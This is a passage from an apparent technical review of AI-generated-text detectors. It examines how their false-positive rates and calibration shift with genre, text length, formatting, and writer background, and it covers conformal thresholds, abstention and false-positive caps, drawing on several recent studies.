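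The average ECE over all 18 tests was 0.057, so a reader would hardly expect the poor result for search-optimised articles. Kirichenko kept news, science and translations out of every training set, so the only human training texts in that test were 180 pieces of free prose. The classifier flagged 52% of the human scientific papers and 38% of the human search-optimised articles, but only 7% of the news. It had apparently learned to recognise free prose rather than human writing. Its AUC was still 0.943, but it caught only 3% of the AI texts at an FPR of 1%.

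The free-prose test set contains no AI texts, so its ECE of 0.173 is the average score and, like the per-class figures for moderators, isn't a calibration error in the usual sense. Five of the 18 tests have this fault, and without them the average ECE falls to 0.044. Kirichenko takes the low Brier score and high ECE on free prose as a sign that good separation doesn't guarantee good calibration, but the missing AI texts make this result weaker evidence than it looks.

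The comparison between DeepSeek and NVIDIA is more convincing. Both tests use the same number of human texts, and the DeepSeek test has a slightly higher AUC but seven times the ECE. The classifier in that test had a stronger penalty on large weights, which probably kept its scores too far from 0 and 1.

No source in the collection supplied both human and AI texts, which limits all of these results. A classifier that received only the name of the source had a median AUC of 1.0000 and a median FPR of 100% at a threshold of 0.5. Recalibrating by genre wouldn't help much if a genre's human texts all came from one website and its AI texts from somewhere else, because the correction could then depend on traces of the website.

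Formatting can matter as much as genre. In one AI-written document, removing the bold markup left every word in place but changed which lines the software treated as headings. The estimated probability of AI authorship fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six versions of the classifier that Kirichenko could apply to the document.

Kirichenko refuses to treat the score as a probability of origin without a representative calibration set, a target population defined in advance, checks for drift, and a published error profile. Defining the population is probably hardest for a commercial product, whose customers may submit anything from résumés to novels.

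Commercial detectors' scores shift with genre. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an older open RoBERTa detector on 1,992 human passages in six genres, and on an equal number from each of four language models. OriginalityAI separated Claude Opus 4's novel excerpts from human ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999. But the AI excerpts scored only about 0.42 on average, while nearly all the human ones scored below 0.004. On a balanced set of such excerpts, a score of 0.4 would be strong evidence of AI authorship, even though, read as a probability, it means the text is slightly more likely to be human.

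The threshold with the largest difference between TPR and FPR was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. Some of that variation means little, because when a detector separates the texts almost perfectly, many thresholds work about equally well. But with a threshold of 0.5 for everything, OriginalityAI missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages across the six genres.

### Length

Ozaman's Kazakh detector flagged human excerpts more often when they were short, and Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain how this can happen without any bias in the training data. Many zero-shot scores are averages over tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more. If human scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ at $n_0$ tokens, it is about $\sigma\sqrt{n_0/n}$ at $n$ tokens. A threshold that was $z$ standard deviations above the human mean is then only $z\sqrt{n/n_0}$ above it, so

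$$\mathrm{FPR}(n)=1-\Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an FPR of 5%, $z$ is 1.645. If the developer sets the threshold at 200 tokens and a user applies it at 10, the threshold is only 0.37 standard deviations above the mean, and the predicted FPR is 36%.

Janga and Zhan tested this on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, with AI-written counterparts from two small open models. The table compares Binoculars with a simpler detector that averages the tokens' log-probabilities under GPT-2. The "single threshold" columns use a threshold set for 5% at 200 tokens.

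| Tokens | FPR predicted by the formula | Binoculars FPR, single threshold | Log-probability FPR, single threshold | Binoculars FPR, threshold per length | AI texts caught by Binoculars, threshold per length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 29.4% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 30% | 24.0% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 21% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 12% | 19.1% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 29.3% |
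| 200 | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 59.1% |

Separate thresholds for each length restored the intended 5%, on average over 300 random splits of the data. (The last column comes from a single split.)

The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. This holds for Binoculars but not for the log-probability detector. The latter's average for human text falls from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, presumably because GPT-2 has little context for predicting the opening words. Short human texts therefore score as less machine-like, and a threshold set on long texts flags too few short ones.

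Length may not explain all of the jump to 19.1% at 100 tokens for Binoculars, because the mix of genres also changes. News makes up only 2.5% of the 200-token human passages, since few of the articles were that long, while the three sources have equal shares at shorter lengths. The short passages are also the openings of longer texts, and these openings may differ from complete short posts.

Correcting for length still leaves large differences in FPR between genres. With a threshold set for 50-token texts, the log-probability detector had an FPR of 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. The pooled rate was close to 5% only because a high rate in one genre offset a low rate in another.

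A correct threshold also doesn't make short text easy to judge. Suppose the average scores at the current length are $\mu_0$ for human texts and $\mu_1$ for AI texts, with standard deviations $s_0$ and $s_1$. To catch a share $1-\beta$ of AI texts at an FPR of $\alpha$, the texts would have to be longer by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}s_0+z_{1-\beta}s_1}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\right)^2.$$

At 200 tokens, the log-probability detector's scores have means of −3.46 and −3.00 and standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.46. Catching 80% of AI texts at an FPR of 5% would take texts about 5.5 times as long, or about 1,100 tokens. This is an extrapolation, since Janga and Zhan tested nothing longer than 200 tokens.

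### Writers

The evidence on writers is harder to turn into a correction. Kirichenko's literature review cites studies, one covering 16 detectors, in which detectors were more likely to flag English essays by non-native speakers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) examines non-native academic writing with 13 detectors and 135,389 document pairs. According to Janga and Zhan's summary, the detectors' FPRs on human text ranged from 0% to 100%, and the study identified editing style as a confound.

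Non-native writers may therefore be the wrong group to recalibrate for. If heavy editing raises the scores, a correction for all second-language writers would be too strong for those whose text is unedited and would not help native speakers whose text is heavily edited. A developer would need texts in which language background and editing vary independently, and these are scarcer than texts labelled with the writer's first language. Kirichenko similarly can't separate the effect of formality from that of genre, because every text labelled "formal register" was a scientific paper.

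### Conformal p-values

Janga and Zhan set their thresholds with conformal p-values, which bound the FPR without requiring calibrated scores or a normal distribution. The evaluator collects $m$ human texts of the relevant kind that played no part in building the detector, and scores them. For a new text $x$ with score $s(x)$, the evaluator counts how many of the human texts score at least as high and calculates

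$$p(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of human texts scoring at least }s(x)}{m+1}.$$

Suppose there are 999 human essays and 19 of them score at least as high as the new one. Then $p=20/1000=0.02$. A school that wants an FPR of at most 5% flags every essay with $p\le0.05$.

The bound holds if a new human-written text is exchangeable with the reference texts, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 essays is equally likely. The new essay's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50. This argument uses only the ranking of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves every p-value unchanged.

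The guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets, so the actual FPR with a particular small set can be far from the target. When Janga and Zhan aimed for an FPR of 5% with Binoculars at 50 tokens, the actual FPR was usually between 1.9% and 10.2% with 100 reference texts, and between 3.7% and 5.9% with 1,000. With $m$ reference texts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so an FPR of 1% requires at least 99 reference texts.

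Exchangeability is hard for a school to satisfy. Published essays from 2019 may not be exchangeable with this year's coursework, and a reference set with few second-language writers guarantees little for them. The evaluator can build a separate reference set for each length, genre or group of writers, but then faces the same sampling problem as in multicalibration. Zhu and colleagues had already proposed conformal thresholds by length in 2025, using ranges with a default width of 100. Such ranges can be too wide. When Janga and Zhan pooled lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars had an FPR of 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

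A p-value of 0.02 means that about 2% of comparable human essays score this high. It doesn't mean that there is a 2% chance that a person wrote the essay or a 98% chance that AI did, because those probabilities also depend on what share of AI essays score this high and how common AI essays are.

In the split of Janga and Zhan's data that supplied the detection rates, Binoculars flagged 10.5% of AI texts and 5.9% of human texts at 10 tokens, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. At 200 tokens it flagged 59.1% and 6.8%, a ratio of 8.7. If a fifth of the texts are AI-written, a flagged text has a 31% chance of being AI-written at 10 tokens and 68% at 200, even though the threshold was $p\le0.05$ at both lengths.

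### Withholding a verdict

Sometimes the best response to a doubtful text is to give no verdict and ask someone to look more closely. Take $c$ and $1-c$ again as the harms of a false accusation and a miss, and suppose a closer look costs $r$. If the text has probability $p$ of being AI-written, abstaining costs less than either verdict when

$$\frac{r}{1-c}<p<1-\frac{r}{c}.$$

With $c=0.9$ and $r=0.02$, a teacher would clear essays scored below 0.20, flag those above 0.978, and read the rest more closely. This rule needs calibrated probabilities. An overconfident detector puts too few texts in the middle range, so it abstains too rarely.

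Janga and Zhan withhold all verdicts at a given text length if the detector catches too few AI texts there, judging by the upper end of a confidence interval. When they required it to catch 80%, all three detectors they tested abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. At 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. Because the decision to abstain doesn't depend on the text's own score, the bound on the FPR still holds for texts that get a verdict. Using the upper end favors the detector, so a cautious school might prefer the lower end.

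Abstaining by confidence is more common. The evaluator sorts the verdicts by confidence, keeps the most confident ones, and plots their error rate (the risk) against the share kept (the coverage). In Kirichenko's 18 tests, the average error rate fell from 4.7% at full coverage to 0.6% at half coverage. In the test on search-optimised articles, it fell only from 20.1% to 8.5%, so a user who chose half coverage based on the average would see about fourteen times the expected error rate there. Kirichenko set no abstention threshold because one chosen after seeing the results would overfit them.

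The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence values. Like the ROC curve, it can look excellent even when the probabilities are wrong.

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) applies confidence-based abstention to peer reviews of scientific papers. The detector compares the claims in a review with those in three AI-generated reviews of the same paper, and combines this comparison with text statistics such as perplexity. It classifies the review as human-written, AI-generated, or written by a human and refined by a language model. At a minimum confidence of 0.80, the detector classified 79% of reviews, 94.7% of them correctly, and left the rest for people to judge.

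They call the confidence "well-calibrated" because it averaged 0.91 for correct verdicts and 0.72 for incorrect ones. These averages show that confidence helps identify errors, but not that it matches how often the verdicts are correct. A detector with the same two averages that was right 60% of the time would have an average confidence of 0.83, which is 23 percentage points too high.

Other results in the paper are more reassuring. The error rates and class sizes imply an overall accuracy of about 88%, and combining this with the two averages gives an average confidence of about 0.89. These figures show no sign of general overconfidence, though overconfidence on some reviews could offset underconfidence on others. The close match also depends on the mix of reviews. More than half of the reviews in the dataset are refined ones, which the detector classified correctly 92% of the time, compared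 with 64% for purely human reviews. It labelled 35% of the human reviews as refined and only 0.7% as AI-generated, so most of its errors on them were milder than an accusation of full AI authorship.

The abstention figures come from familiar language models. When Duarte and colleagues tested the detector on reviews from other models, it recognised 67% of the AI reviews, down from 91%, and 65% when the prompts were also new. They don't report accuracy and coverage for those reviews, so it is unclear whether a threshold of 0.80 would still work.

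Their last test shows that detectors with high AUCs can still disagree widely on a new collection. For telling AI reviews from purely human ones, Sem-Detect had an AUC of 0.999 and EditLens, a detector from Pangram, had 0.998. On reviews of about 600 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, Sem-Detect classified 5% as AI-generated and EditLens 24%. Nobody knows the true share. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions, because EditLens measures how much AI has edited a text and so can classify a human review as AI-generated if AI has polished it thoroughly.

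### Capping the false-positive rate

An institution that needs only a yes-or-no decision doesn't have to interpret the scores. Jabarian and Imas recommend that it choose the highest FPR it will accept, set each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, and compare how many AI texts the detectors then miss. This makes detectors comparable even though a score of 0.9 may mean different things from different detectors. The table gives the share of AI passages missed, as a range over the four language models.

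| Cap on the FPR | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

Tied scores probably explain why GPTZero went from missing at most 2.9% of AI passages to missing all of them. Its FPR was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages apparently shared its top score with most of the AI passages. No threshold could exclude those human passages without excluding the AI ones too. GPTZero was therefore only slightly over the 0.5% FPR cap, and its 100% miss rate reflects coarse scores rather than an inability to recognise AI text.

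The strictest caps are also hard to verify with 1,992 human passages. A cap of 0.5% allows about ten false positives, and a threshold that produces ten could have a true FPR from about 0.2% to 0.9%. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, which a single false positive would exceed. They set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the results, so the miss rates are somewhat optimistic.

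A cap on the false-positive rate can replace calibrated probabilities when every flagged text is handled the same way, such as with a second reading, and the human texts resemble those used to set the threshold. Setting the cap doesn't require knowing the prevalence of AI text, which makes it practical for a platform that screens reviews. But the share of flags that are correct still depends on that prevalence, and anyone who has to weigh a flag against other evidence, such as drafts or an interview, needs a probability or a likelihood ratio.

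An overall FPR cap can also hide which writers' work is wrongly flagged. Half of the human passages in this test are novel excerpts, and only 300 are short reviews. If all ten permitted false positives were reviews, the FPR for reviews would be 3.3%.

The same applies to individuals. A student who submits forty essays under a false-positive cap of 0.5% has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student's style stays much the same from one essay to the next. Most students would then have a risk lower than 18%, while a few whose ordinary prose resembles AI text could be flagged repeatedly.
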